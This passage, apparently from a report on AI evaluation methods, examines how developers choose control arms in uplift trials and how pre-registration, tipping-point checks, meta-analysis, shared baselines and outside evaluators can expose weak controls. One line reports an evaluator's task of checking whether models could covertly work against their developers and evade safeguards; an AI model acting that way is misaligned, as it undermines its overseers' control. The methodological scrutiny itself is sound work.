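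This is moderately good evidence for detailed plans, but the difference disappeared at the 10% threshold. Trials with plans also didn't differ significantly from unregistered trials, perhaps because different kinds of researchers choose to register. Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for the journal and some characteristics of the researchers, but careful teams may still be more likely both to write plans and to avoid p-hacking. If journals required plans, careless teams would write them too, and the benefit might shrink.

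Many of the registrations were also late or vague. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as registered if its entry predated the trial's end, and only 29 articles had an entry that predated the start. An entry made halfway through can still restrict the analysis, but half of the control's data already exist by then. About a third of the results in registered articles concerned outcomes that weren't in the registration, and some entries described outcomes as vaguely as "health outcomes". Surprisingly, Brodeur and colleagues found no clear link between vague descriptions of outcomes and p-hacking, though they had few articles to test this on.

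The largest difference appears in psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Journals accept registered reports before the results are known, so they can't reject a study for a disappointing result, and researchers don't need a positive result to get published. Both effects would lower the share of positive results. But researchers choose the format, and may choose it for ideas they doubt or for repeating earlier experiments, so some of the gap probably reflects what they tested.

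A funder could get stronger evidence by randomly choosing which of its trials must file a detailed plan, but even that would mostly show whether plans reduce selective analysis. None of these studies tested whether registration leads researchers to pick fairer controls. The share of placebo trials in heart medicine stayed nearly constant, which gives no sign that it does.

### Registering a weak control

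The circuit-board company could register the printed manual as its control, follow the plan exactly and report a gain of 35 points. Its record would be accurate, but 15 of those points would still come from taking web search away from the control.

Registration makes it harder to run several controls and report only the most convenient one, as long as the entry lists every arm. Franco and colleagues (2016), as summarised by Brodeur and colleagues, found that about 40% of publications from pre-registered social science experiments failed to report all the experimental conditions. Readers could discover the omissions because the original designs were on record.

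A company can also choose a weak control before it registers the trial. Suppose it tests three manuals of different quality in pilots, registers the one that scored lowest as its control, and then runs a fresh trial. The new data remove the false gain that came from chance. But the company will probably still have picked the worst manual, and the registered trial will accurately measure how weak it is. The specimen entry lists pilots for this reason, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to report every pilot finding and the changes that followed.

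Listing the pilots helps readers judge the choice of control, but only review before the trial can correct it. A reviewer of a registered report can ask why the control arm has no web search while the company can still easily add it. After the trial, answering that objection would take a second trial. Reviewers can still miss a weak control, particularly if they don't know what tools people in the field normally use. A company that dislikes their advice can also withdraw the study and run it elsewhere.

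### A framework for AI trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 workshop paper, combines many of these requirements in 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Under these guidelines, a team should publish its plan with a version history, choose a single main outcome in advance, score both arms by the same rules, and explain every departure from the plan. If the team changes its main outcome after seeing data, it should report both the original analysis and the new one.

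The framework ties the strength of a claim to how much others can check, in four levels:

- Disclosure: the team says whether it registered the trial and followed the plan.
- Sharing: it posts the plan, data and code where others can use them.
- Verification: an independent party confirms that these materials are complete and that the registration predates the data.
- Repeatability: other researchers test whether the result holds with the same analysis, with a different reasonable analysis, and with new participants.

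For someone worried about the control, sharing is a large improvement on disclosure, because the statement "we pre-registered this trial" could refer to either the vague entry or the specimen. But a trial that used the printed manual as its control could still pass all four levels, since anyone who repeated it with the same manual would again find a gain of about 35 points.

The framework's template for stating results is more useful here because it includes a named counterfactual. For the example trial, a completed version might read: "Among adults with no background in electronics, access to the model for two hours raised the share who found the fault by 20 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 31), compared with web search without AI summaries." The template also requires a warning that other settings need further evidence. A team could put the result sentence in its registration with only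 the numbers blank, which would make it awkward to drop the comparison from the announcement later.

The framework allows several kinds of control, including no tool, another tool and standard practice, without specifying which suits which question. Its recommended significance level for new claims about AI, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, may even encourage weak controls. To keep a 95% chance of detecting the gain at that level, the circuit-board trial would need about 238 people per arm against web search, up from 156, but only about 70 against the printed manual. A team with little money would therefore have another reason to pick the manual.

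Nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines improves AI trials. The paper says that the framework has not been through systematic community review or a pilot, and recommends both before anyone relies on it. It also rejects a lighter version for small teams, arguing that the guidelines depend on each other. Many of the parts have a long record in other fields, but the additions for AI, such as the rules on model versions, do not. The economics evidence gives some reason to expect detailed plans to help.

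### Registered AI trials

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the clearest example of registration among the AI uplift trials described so far. The team registered its main outcome and a partial milestone for each task. It planned its subgroup comparisons in advance, except for two based on how heavily people used language models and YouTube. It stated that it devised the pooled analysis, which estimated a 1.4-fold benefit, after the results were known. Because so few people completed the workflow, readers might otherwise mistake the 1.4-fold figure for the result that the trial was designed to measure.

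Hong and colleagues registered their statistical plan before unblinding, the point at which researchers learn which results belong to which arm. That was early enough to stop them from choosing an analysis by its result, but the control arm may already have finished its work by then. Any commitment about the control therefore has to come from the trial's original registration. The paper describes the control arm's tools in detail, but the team wrote that description after the trial. To find out whether the control changed, a reader has to compare the description with the original, dated registration.

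Trials that appear only in a developer's own report are harder to check. McCaslin and colleagues cite Anthropic's weapons-planning trial of its Claude 4 models as an example of a test that can be very informative, but is less so if outsiders can't examine the method. Without a dated plan, outsiders can't tell whether the developer fixed the control at the start or revised it later, and they have no good reason to assume either.

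### Keeping part of a plan secret

Developers have a legitimate reason not to publish everything about a misuse trial, because the tasks and grading rubric could show an attacker which steps matter most. The control arm's tools, time, pay and recruitment rules are rarely dangerous to reveal, so a developer can usually publish those and withhold the rest.

For the rest, it can make a sealed deposit, which fixes the plan's contents and date without making them public. Some registries already allow this. The American Economic Association's registry lets researchers hide an entry's details until a chosen date, and Brodeur and colleagues found no entry in their sample that was still hidden. A developer that never wants to publish its plan could give it to a trusted outsider instead. For benchmark tests, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent party, such as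 a government AI institute, and including a statement from that party in the public report. In an uplift trial, the independent party could confirm that the control in the report matches the one in the plan.

A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even a comma produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. If the plan is short and easy to guess, an outsider could hash likely versions until one matches, so the developer should add some random characters to the file before hashing it. An auditor who is later shown the plan can recalculate the string and confirm that the plan hasn't changed.

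A hash proves that a plan existed, but not that it was the only one. A company could deposit ten plans, each naming a different control, run all ten controls and reveal only the plan whose control scored lowest. This would inflate the gain as much as picking the lowest of ten unregistered controls, and the plan would still have a genuine time stamp. Sealed deposits therefore need a public, numbered list, and the company should have to account for every deposit on it.

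A sealed plan also fits awkwardly into the four levels of the 2026 framework, where sharing comes before verification. An independent party can verify a sealed plan even though the developer hasn't shared it. Readers would have to trust the verifier's judgement of whether the hidden tasks were suitable.

### When the tools change during a trial

An AI model may be changed or withdrawn during a trial that lasts weeks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that a company may update a model mid-study without announcing it, and that a major release may tempt participants in the control arm to break the rules by using AI. It recommends fixing the model version where possible, but a team can't do this if the developer has withdrawn the earlier version.

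A team can also register a rule for which models are allowed, instead of a specific version. Hong and colleagues let the treatment arm use any model from three companies, so participants could use models released in the trial's final weeks without departing from the design. This approach is useful for measuring what people gain from access to current AI, but the result can't be attributed to any one model. The team should state in the registration whether the trial is meant to measure the gain from access to current AI or from a particular model.

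Some changes need an amendment, a dated revision that leaves the earlier version readable. Suppose a search engine introduces AI summaries halfway through the circuit-board trial, and the company can't turn them off. The control's score rises from 40% in the first half to 45% in the second. If the halves are the same size, the combined gain is 17.5 points, which isn't the gain in either half. Because each half has people from both arms, the company can report a gain of 20 points without summaries and 15 with them.

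Anyone who approves an amendment should not have seen the scores for each arm. If they have, they can approve changes that move the gain in a convenient direction and reject those that don't, which amounts to choosing the control by its result. The specimen entry could prevent this by naming in advance who may approve changes and stating that those people will see no scores until the trial ends.

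## Checking a reported gain for a convenient control

Many researchers never publish a detailed plan, so readers often have to judge a control from the results alone. With both arms' scores, they can work out how much the conclusion depends on the control. To tell whether the control was weak, they need more information, such as results from elsewhere, several related trials, or the task and its data.

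### How far the control would have to move

Suppose the circuit-board company has promised extra safeguards for any model that at least doubles people's chance of finding the fault. In its safety trial, the treatment arm scores 60% and the control arm 35%. The ratio is about 1.7, so the company adds no safeguards. Dividing the treatment score by the threshold gives 60%/2 = 30%, so the model would have met the threshold if the control arm had scored 30% or lower. Readers can then ask whether a fairer control might have scored at least five percentage points lower.

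This is a tipping-point analysis, which also works for other measures. For a threshold of d on the difference, the conclusion reverses at C = T − d. For a threshold of g on the share of the gap closed, it reverses at C = (T − g)/(1 − g). If the company had promised to act once the model closed half the gap, the control would have had to fall to 20% to reverse the conclusion, so the same trial's conclusion would have looked much harder to reverse.

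Medical researchers mostly use the method for missing data. *Clinical effectiveness of a digitally delivered balance program for older adults* reports that people in the program had fewer falls, but 56 of them dropped out, compared with 32 in the control group. The researchers calculated that the benefit would disappear if the program's dropouts had averaged two falls each, 3.3 times the average of 0.6 among those who stayed, which they considered implausible. Assuming the worst possible outcome for every dropout did reverse the result, but few results would hold under that assumption.

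A trial can have one tipping point for its estimate and another for its confidence interval. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* gives a simulated example in which the estimated benefit stopped being statistically significant when missing patients in the treatment group were 4.7 points worse than predicted, and reached zero at 7.2 points. If the circuit-board trial had 100 people per arm, the 95% interval for its ratio of 1.7 would run from about 1.3 to 2.3. The estimate is below the threshold of 2, but the interval includes it, so the company could rule out a doubling only if the control had scored above about 40%.

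Holding T fixed can also mislead, because changes to the deadline or the choice of volunteers affect both arms. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes two trials that used a two-way analysis, which varies the assumptions about both arms to find combinations that change the conclusion. In the circuit-board trial, a control score of 32% wouldn't reverse the result by itself, but it would if better elicitation also raised the treatment score to 64%.

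The method can also separate a strong claim from a fragile one. Microsoft's diagnostic system scored 85.5% and the physicians scored 19.9%. If the physicians had scored 21.4%, only 1.5 points higher, the system would no longer have been more than four times as accurate, but it would still have beaten them at any physician score below 85.5%.

### Comparing the control with results from elsewhere

To estimate what a fair control would have scored, which a tipping point doesn't show, readers can look at how similar people, or the same method, performed in other studies.

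Some areas of medicine have enough trials to make this check fairly systematic. *Placebo Response to Oral Administration in Osteoarthritis Clinical Trials* (Wen, Luo and colleagues, 2022) used 130 trials with 12,673 participants to model how patients respond to a placebo. The response was associated with baseline symptom severity, trial size and year of publication. Someone reading a new trial could use such a model to predict how much its placebo group should improve, then look for an explanation if the group improved much less.

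The comparison has to allow for ordinary differences between studies. Suppose 50 people in the circuit-board control arm average 25% with web search, while people in other studies average 40% on the same boards. The standard error is 6 points for the control arm and 2 points for the outside average, and true scores vary between studies with a standard deviation of 5 points because the volunteers and instructions differ. The standard error of the gap is then √(6² + 2² + 5²), or about 8 points. The observed gap of 15 points is 1.9 times that, which is suspicious but just short of conventional significance. A reader who ignored the variation between studies would get 2.4 and be too confident that something was wrong.

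Machine-learning researchers can compare baselines more directly, because many papers test the same method on the same public data. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) makes this comparison for models that learn from networks, such as the bonds in a molecule or the links between web pages. Ritzert used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers, then checked whether an earlier paper had reported a significantly better score for the same method on the same dataset. In the version of 15 October 2026, this was true of at least one result in 67.1% of the analysed papers.

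Only 16.8% of individual results fell short. The figure for papers is much higher because a paper counts if any of its results fell short. If each result independently had a 16.8% chance of falling short, a paper with six comparable results would have a 67% chance of containing at least one that did.

In 38.5% of the cases that Ritzert measured, using the better score for the baseline closed at least half the distance between the reported baseline and the best known method. For example, suppose a paper reports a baseline's accuracy as 70%, an earlier paper got 76% with the same method, and the best known method scores 80%. Using the earlier score would close 6 of the 10 points, or 60%.

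There are several innocent explanations:

- The researchers may not have known about the better score. Shortfalls were less common on a group of datasets with a maintained leaderboard, where better scores are easy to look up.
- They may have had too little time or computing power to tune the baseline well, a problem that the surveys of weak baselines described earlier also found.
- The two scores may not be comparable. Ritzert matches methods by name, but two teams can use one name for slightly different methods, and the leaderboard may also combine results from different test procedures.

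Comparing each result with the best earlier one also produces false alarms. Suppose ten papers have tested a method equally well, so their scores differ only by chance. An eleventh paper that tests it just as well still has about a 14% chance of scoring significantly below the best of the ten. Ritzert doesn't correct for multiple comparisons, and counts any difference as significant if neither paper reports a standard deviation. Some of the 16.8% are therefore probably false alarms. But when Ritzert checked ten papers by hand, the extraction had missed about a third of their results, so it may have missed some better earlier scores.

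### Linking several trials

Network meta-analysis can compare controls that no trial has compared directly. Suppose one trial finds that the company's model adds 35 points over a printed manual, and another finds that it adds 20 points over web search. Subtracting the second gain from the first suggests that people score 15 points higher with web search than with the manual. Fernández-Castilla and Van den Noortgate (2022), in *Network meta-analysis in psychology and educational sciences*, give the general rule for two treatments, A and B, that researchers have each compared with C:

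d(A, B) = d(A, C) − d(B, C)

where d is the difference in outcome between the two conditions. The indirect estimate is less precise than the gains it comes from. If each gain has a standard error of 8 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 11.

A full network combines many such paths with any direct comparisons. To find out whether the kind of control matters, researchers can treat each kind as if it were a separate treatment. Nikolakopoulou, Chaimani and colleagues (2023), in *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?*, did this with 123 trials of psychotherapy for depression, which had four kinds of control. They measured how many patients' symptoms fell by at least half, and reported odds ratios. (The odds are the share who improve divided by the share who don't, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's.)

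The table shows their results for cognitive behavioural therapy. The last column converts them to percentage points, assuming that 25% of people improve with no treatment. Under that assumption, about 45% would improve with therapy.

| Control | Odds ratio for therapy (95% interval) | Gain if 25% improve untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 4.59 (3.51 to 5.99) | 30 points |
| No treatment | 2.46 (1.81 to 3.33) | 20 points |
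| Psychological placebo | 2.23 (1.41 to 3.52) | 18 points |
| Pill placebo | 1.70 (0.99 to 2.93) | 13 points |

No trial in this network compared a waiting list directly with no treatment. In trials that compared the therapy directly with one or the other, its odds ratio was 4.83 against a waiting list and 2.17 against no treatment. Dividing the first by the second suggests that the odds of improving are 2.2 times as high with no treatment as on a waiting list. Including comparisons made through the other therapies lowers the estimate to about 1.9.

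These calculations assume that the trials are similar in everything else that affects the gain, an assumption statisticians call transitivity. If the trial with the manual recruited beginners and the trial with web search recruited electricians, the difference of 15 points would partly reflect who took part. In depression research, trials with waiting lists differ from trials with usual care in how they recruit patients and deliver therapy. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) adjusted for such differences and still found larger effects in the trials with waiting lists.

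If the assumption holds, direct and indirect estimates of the same comparison should agree apart from chance. Researchers can test this agreement, called consistency, wherever they have both estimates. Fernández-Castilla and Van den Noortgate found inconsistency in about 28% of the psychology and education networks they reviewed. Passing the test is only weak reassurance when the trials are small. For example, a third circuit-board trial might compare the manual directly with web search and find a difference of 2 points instead of 15. If each result had a standard error of 8 points, the disagreement could still be due to chance.

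Nikolakopoulou and colleagues warn that their assumptions may not hold. Psychotherapy patients know whether they are getting therapy, so hope may improve outcomes more in the treatment arm than in the control arm. Combining the trials wouldn't remove this bias.

A more serious problem arises when developers choose controls for convenience. *Network meta-analysis, a new statistical technique at urologists' disposal* points out that transitivity fails if the choice of comparator is associated with how well the treatments work. Suppose one AI model adds 20 points over web search, and its developer tests it against web search. Another model adds only 10 points over web search, so its developer tests it against a manual, with which people score 15 points lower than with web search, and reports a gain of 25. An analyst who assumed that the two models were equally good would conclude that the choice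 of control changed the reported gain by 5 points, when it actually changed it by 15.

### Building a stronger baseline

Someone with the task and the data can build and run a better baseline. This used to take a lot of specialised work, but language models can now do much of it. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 36 prediction tasks from papers that introduced deep-learning methods, which use large neural networks, in leading scientific journals. Claude Opus 5 attempted each task five separate times, and each time it had to write one program that ran for at most 30 minutes on ordinary processors and used no pretrained model.

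The tasks use different scores, so Ellington and colleagues calculate how much of a gap the new baseline recovers:

(baseline − trivial)/(deep learning − trivial)

Here "trivial" is the score of a very crude predictor, such as one that always gives the most common answer. On a task of predicting which DNA strands bind to each other, the trivial predictor is right 50% of the time and the published method 83.5%. A baseline that was right 70% of the time would recover 20 points of that 33.5-point gap, or about 60%.

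The automatically built baselines recovered a median of 95.5% of the gap and a mean of 85.7%. The typical baseline matched or beat the published method in 12 of the 36 studies and recovered less than half the gap in 6.

The trivial predictor is itself a control, and a weak one makes the recovered share larger. On a task about how chemicals change gene activity, the trivial predictor's answers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true values, and the published method's had 0.97. A baseline with a correlation of 0.92 would recover about half the gap. If the trivial predictor had scored zero, the same baseline would recover 95%. This problem doesn't affect the 12 studies in which the baseline matched or beat the published method, because the baseline would recover at least the whole gap with any trivial predictor that scores below the published method.

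A baseline could also score well because the test answers leaked to the program or the model that wrote it. Ellington and colleagues kept the answers outside the environment where Claude worked, blocked internet access, and audited the records of every attempt. The task documentation often gave the published method's score, but this doesn't reveal the answers. Claude might still have seen some of the datasets or papers during its training. In a separate test on nine tasks, the median share recovered fell from 0.88 when Claude had the full paper and data to 0.17 when it had only the abstract and the unlabelled test inputs. Claude should have done better with the abstract if it had memorised the answers, but nine tasks can't rule out memorisation in the other studies.

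The choice of tasks limits how far the result generalises. Every study had public data, and Ellington and colleagues used the first complete set they found that covered eight scientific fields and several journals. They chose the tasks without using any baseline results, so they couldn't pick the papers that were easiest to beat. But papers with public data may differ from other papers, and 36 tasks are too few to compare fields or journals.

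Of the 157 working baseline programs, 47 used a neural-network library, so not all the new baselines were simple in the usual sense. Ellington and colleagues also compared the baselines with published scores instead of rerunning the deep-learning methods. For 13 tasks, a single published score covered several ways of dividing the data, while the baseline used only one.

A baseline's failure to match the published method is weaker evidence than a success, because the baseline may have been badly built. In a task that involved predicting finger forces from nerve and muscle signals, the median baseline recovered 101% of the gap when the documentation called for a separate model for each person and direction of movement. Without that documentation, it recovered 15%. A critic could also exaggerate the case against a published method by building many baselines and reporting the one with the best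 test score, which is the same selection error as reporting the highest of several controls.

### Weak controls and intent

Even clear evidence that a control was weak rarely shows that the team weakened it on purpose, because honest teams so often produce weak controls. Suppose 5% of teams weaken their control deliberately, 60% of the rest do so by accident, and all of these weak controls are detectable. Out of 1,000 teams, 50 would have a deliberately weak control and 570 an accidentally weak one, so the chance that a given weak control was deliberate would be about 8%.

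A larger shortfall, or several that all favour the same product, could raise that probability. But a team that doesn't know the right baseline can also produce a large shortfall, and a team that tunes only its own method will favour it every time. Establishing intent takes evidence like the e-mails and testimony in the electricity cases.

### Which checks system cards allow

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 gives enough information for a tipping-point analysis. The result would have reached the cut-off of 2.8 times if the control group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, or if the group with the model had scored 70% instead of 63%. Smaller changes in both scores, such as to 24% and 68%, would also have been enough.

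*Claude 4*, an online summary of the card, reports ±13 points for both scores. If these are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.6. The trial therefore couldn't establish whether the true uplift was above or below the cut-off, which supports Anthropic's decision to treat the result cautiously.

Readers can't apply the same check to Anthropic's own criterion in the Mythos Preview trial, because that criterion doesn't use the control group. They can apply it to a threshold of their own, such as double the control group's score. According to *Section 2*, the highest-scoring group with Mythos Preview averaged 68% of the available points, about 2.5 times the control group's 27%. It would have fallen short of double if the control group had averaged more than 34%.

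Comparison with outside data is much harder. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic was the only one of seven AI companies to have published a human uplift trial. Even if other companies publish trials, their control scores will be comparable only if they use similar tasks, people and grading rules. A company could make comparison easier by running its control arm on a task that others already use, as well as on its confidential task.

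A small network meta-analysis of Anthropic's trials is possible, since some share a model or an internet-only control. But the groups are tiny, the trials had different deadlines, and there are too few published comparisons to test consistency properly, so the result would mostly reflect assumptions about how similar the trials were.

Outsiders can build stronger baselines for any public benchmark in a system card, but for a confidential biology task, someone with access would have to run a new control arm, for example one whose participants get better search training or more time. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5.1, urges the company to expand its tests with human participants and work with third parties on independent risk assessments. A third party given access to the task could check the control without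 making the dangerous details public.

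## Rules that limit who chooses the control and how

Pre-registration can stop a company from changing its control after seeing the scores, and outsiders can sometimes show afterwards that a control was weak, but in both cases the company still chooses the control. Several rules would limit that choice or make it matter less.

### Several controls in one trial

One rule would require a company to run more than one control and publish every result. Suppose the circuit-board company runs four arms.

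| What the arm may use | Share who find the fault | New model's gain over this arm | People needed per arm to detect that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search without AI | 40% | 20 points | 156 |
| Web search and last year's model | 50% | 10 points | 640 |
| Web search and the best model already on sale | 55% | 5 points | 2,530 |
| Web search and the new model | 60% | | |

Of the total gain of 20 points, last year's model accounts for 10, the best model on sale for another 5, and the new model for the last 5. With this breakdown, the sales team can't present all 20 points as the new model's achievement, and the safety team can't report only the last 5.

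The strongest control determines the size of the trial. If the company puts 2,530 people in each of the last two arms, the weaker controls need only about 80 people with web search and 370 with last year's model, because all three comparisons share the arm with the new model. If the company can afford only 156 people per arm, it can still run all four arms, but the 95% interval for the 5-point gain would extend from about −6 to 16 points. Testing three gains instead of one also raises the chance of a false positive. Dividing the significance level by three corrects for this but requires about 25% more people.

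A trial of job training in Rwanda shows how much a second control can change a conclusion. McIntosh and Zeitlin (2022), in *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness*, studied 1,848 poor, underemployed young people. Public lotteries assigned them to training, to a cash grant of one of four sizes, to both, or to neither. After 18 months, people offered training had saved about 60% more than those who got nothing, and their productive assets were worth more than twice as much. But cash of equal cost did more for income, consumption, assets and well-being, and training did better only on business knowledge. With only one control, the trial could have supported the conclusion that training works, if the control got nothing, or that training is worse than handing out the money, if the control got cash.

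A company could still game this rule, for example by announcing only the gain over the weakest control. It could also keep the inconvenient arm so small that its result is bound to be "not significant", or choose a poor older model. The rule would need to set minimum arm sizes, specify how to pick the models, and require anyone who reports one gain to report them all alongside it.

### A control that everyone shares

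Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed standard control bundles for common settings, such as academic research or professional services. A bundle for repair work might consist of web search with AI summaries off, two named manuals, one named AI model and an hour of practice. A company that had to use this bundle couldn't weaken the control by picking a bad manual, and readers could compare the company's gain with a rival's.

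Such comparisons are hard to make in any other way. One researcher explained that when reviewers ask how another model would have done, the team can't simply rerun the study the way it could rerun a benchmark, because it would have to recruit new participants.

A bundle that includes an AI model stays the same only if the model does. The proposals therefore include fixing the model version for the length of a study, labeling the model and its configuration, and providing access to older versions through secure research environments. These measures depend on the developer's cooperation. An open-weights model would be easier to keep fixed because researchers can store their own copy.

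Companies currently use different comparison years. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists its members' thresholds as of May 2025. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Anthropic compared its own with the online resources available in 2023. The same model could show more uplift by OpenAI's definition than by Anthropic's.

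Development economists have already tested cash as a common comparator. Nutrition and training programmes have little in common, but an agency can compare each with giving people the money it costs. McIntosh and Zeitlin (2023), in *Cash versus Kind*, explain that cash has well-documented benefits, is cheaper to deliver now that mobile payments exist, and can be matched to the cost of almost any programme. They cite a proposal to treat cash as the "index fund" of aid, a standard return that more complicated programmes should have to beat.

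Their trial covered 248 Rwandan villages and a nutrition programme that cost $142 per household. Neither the programme nor cash transfers of equal cost improved the main child health outcomes within about a year. The programme increased savings, while the cash increased consumption and helped households pay off debt.

Equal cost is hard to arrange because nobody knows exactly what a programme will cost until it has ended. McIntosh and Zeitlin randomly varied the size of the grants around the expected cost, then used regression to estimate the effect of cash at the actual cost. In the job-training trial, they expected the programme to cost $464 per person, but it cost $332. Their smallest grant cost $394, so they had to extrapolate. The error was probably small, since larger grants achieved little more than smaller ones. In another trial, though, how costs are counted could determine whether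 the programme or cash appears more effective.

Even when the control is cash, evaluators still have choices to make, such as what to hand out with the money. In the nutrition trial, the charity that paid the grants also gave out a flyer about the importance of child nutrition. The timing of the measurement matters too. When McIntosh and Zeitlin (2022), in *Skills and Liquidity Barriers to Youth Employment*, followed up with the job-training participants after three and a half years, training was improving how productively people used their time, while cash was raising savings and well-being. The US aid agency USAID supported five such studies but, according to Devex, a news site about international development, regarded the method as "one of several tools".

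These trials show that a common comparator is practical and can change a verdict. It may not work as well for AI, because a frozen model soon becomes outdated. Once attackers have something better, the gain over the frozen model overstates what a new model adds. Whoever maintains the bundle could replace it every year or two and run the old and new versions side by side in one trial. If the new bundle scored 8 points higher, readers could convert older results by subtracting 8 points from each gain. Each conversion adds error, though. If each had a standard error of 3 points, a chain of four would have a standard error of 6.

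Influence over the bundle would also become valuable, because a weak bundle would distort every trial that used it. AI companies would expect a role in writing it, since they know the most about their models. Even with a fair bundle, a company selling a product could pick tasks on which the bundle is poor.

### An absolute limit beside the gain

An absolute limit guards against danger that a moving baseline hides, which a researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called a "boiling frog" problem. In the earlier example, each of a developer's five models made an attack 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the one before. If the chance of success was 10% at the start, the models raise it to 13%, 17%, 22%, 29% and 37%. A threshold of 1.5 times the previous model would never be reached, but a rule requiring safeguards at a 25% chance of success would apply to the fourth model.

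An absolute limit on its own does not account for what people could do without the model. If 30% of people succeed with web search alone, a model that helps nobody would still cross the 25% limit, and its developer would have to pay for safeguards that prevent nothing. Publishing the gain beside the level shows when this happens. When the level is high and the gain is small, restricting one model may achieve little, but the danger is still real. The Frontier Model Forum's brief suggests that society as a whole may need to respond in such cases.

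Most companies have no precise limit of this kind. According to the brief, the biosafety threshold that its members broadly share is itself a gain, because a model meets it by "significantly" helping people with limited expertise compared with other available resources. The brief acknowledges that "significantly" has no agreed definition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit would make any later weakening visible.

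An absolute limit removes the reason to adjust the control but increases the reason to lower the treatment arm's score. If graders became strict enough to halve every score, the circuit-board company's 60% and 40% would become 30% and 20%. The ratio would still be 1.5, but the treatment arm would fall from above a 50% limit to below it. A developer could get a similar result with harder tasks or weaker elicitation. The rule would therefore have to fix the task and the grading along with the limit. A control arm would still be a useful check, since an unusually low control score would suggest that the task had become harder or the grading stricter.

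### An outside evaluator

A more direct rule would let someone outside the company choose the control. This might matter, because in the antipsychotic trials described earlier, the sponsor's identity helped to predict which drug won. But those trials don't show that outsiders would have chosen better comparisons, and an outsider may know less about which tools people use.

The outsider's independence depends on who selects and pays it. Suppose four honest evaluators would each choose a slightly different control, so that their measured gains would vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer that knows their habits could lower its reported gain by about 5 points on average by hiring the one likely to find the smallest gain. A regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to.

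In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, the two companies and four others signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on, and that they face much more powerful companies and possible conflicts of interest.

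Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes an arrangement that Anthropic announced in October. It gives six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question, but can't veto METR's findings.

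SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has much less freedom. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so it is the evaluator closest to the uplift trials. But it is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where evaluators do narrowly defined investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

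Evaluators' funding also varies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, while nonprofits would use their own money, and that Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators are supposed to be independent of the developer, for example by not holding its shares or receiving its funding. Accenture's contract is hard to reconcile with that condition. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding and access are unsettled.

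OpenAI announced its first four evaluators in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
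- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

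None of the tasks reported for either company's evaluators includes choosing or running the control arm of an uplift trial. The closest thing is review after the fact, such as the reviews METR published in October and November of the sections on misalignment and automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. The section on automated research concerns the threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress, so a reviewer could object to its baseline, but only after the company has used that baseline to make its decision. To have a say over controls, evaluators would have to be involved while the company is still designing the trial.

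Evaluators could try to secure this right in their contracts. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that contracts can guarantee the right to publish, though the paper adds that this depends on the researchers' bargaining power. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to enter the building probably has little bargaining power.

### Paying for honest baselines

Instead of taking the choice away, a rule could make a false baseline unprofitable. Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues (2017), in *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs*, designed such a rule for electricity customers, who can otherwise inflate their baselines as the Maine paper mills did. The simplest version has four steps:

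1. Each customer reports how much electricity it expects to use during a coming shortage.
2. The company running the programme picks some customers at random and asks them to cut their use.
3. It pays each of these customers for every unit by which their use falls below their report.
4. It charges every other customer a penalty for each unit by which their use falls below their report.

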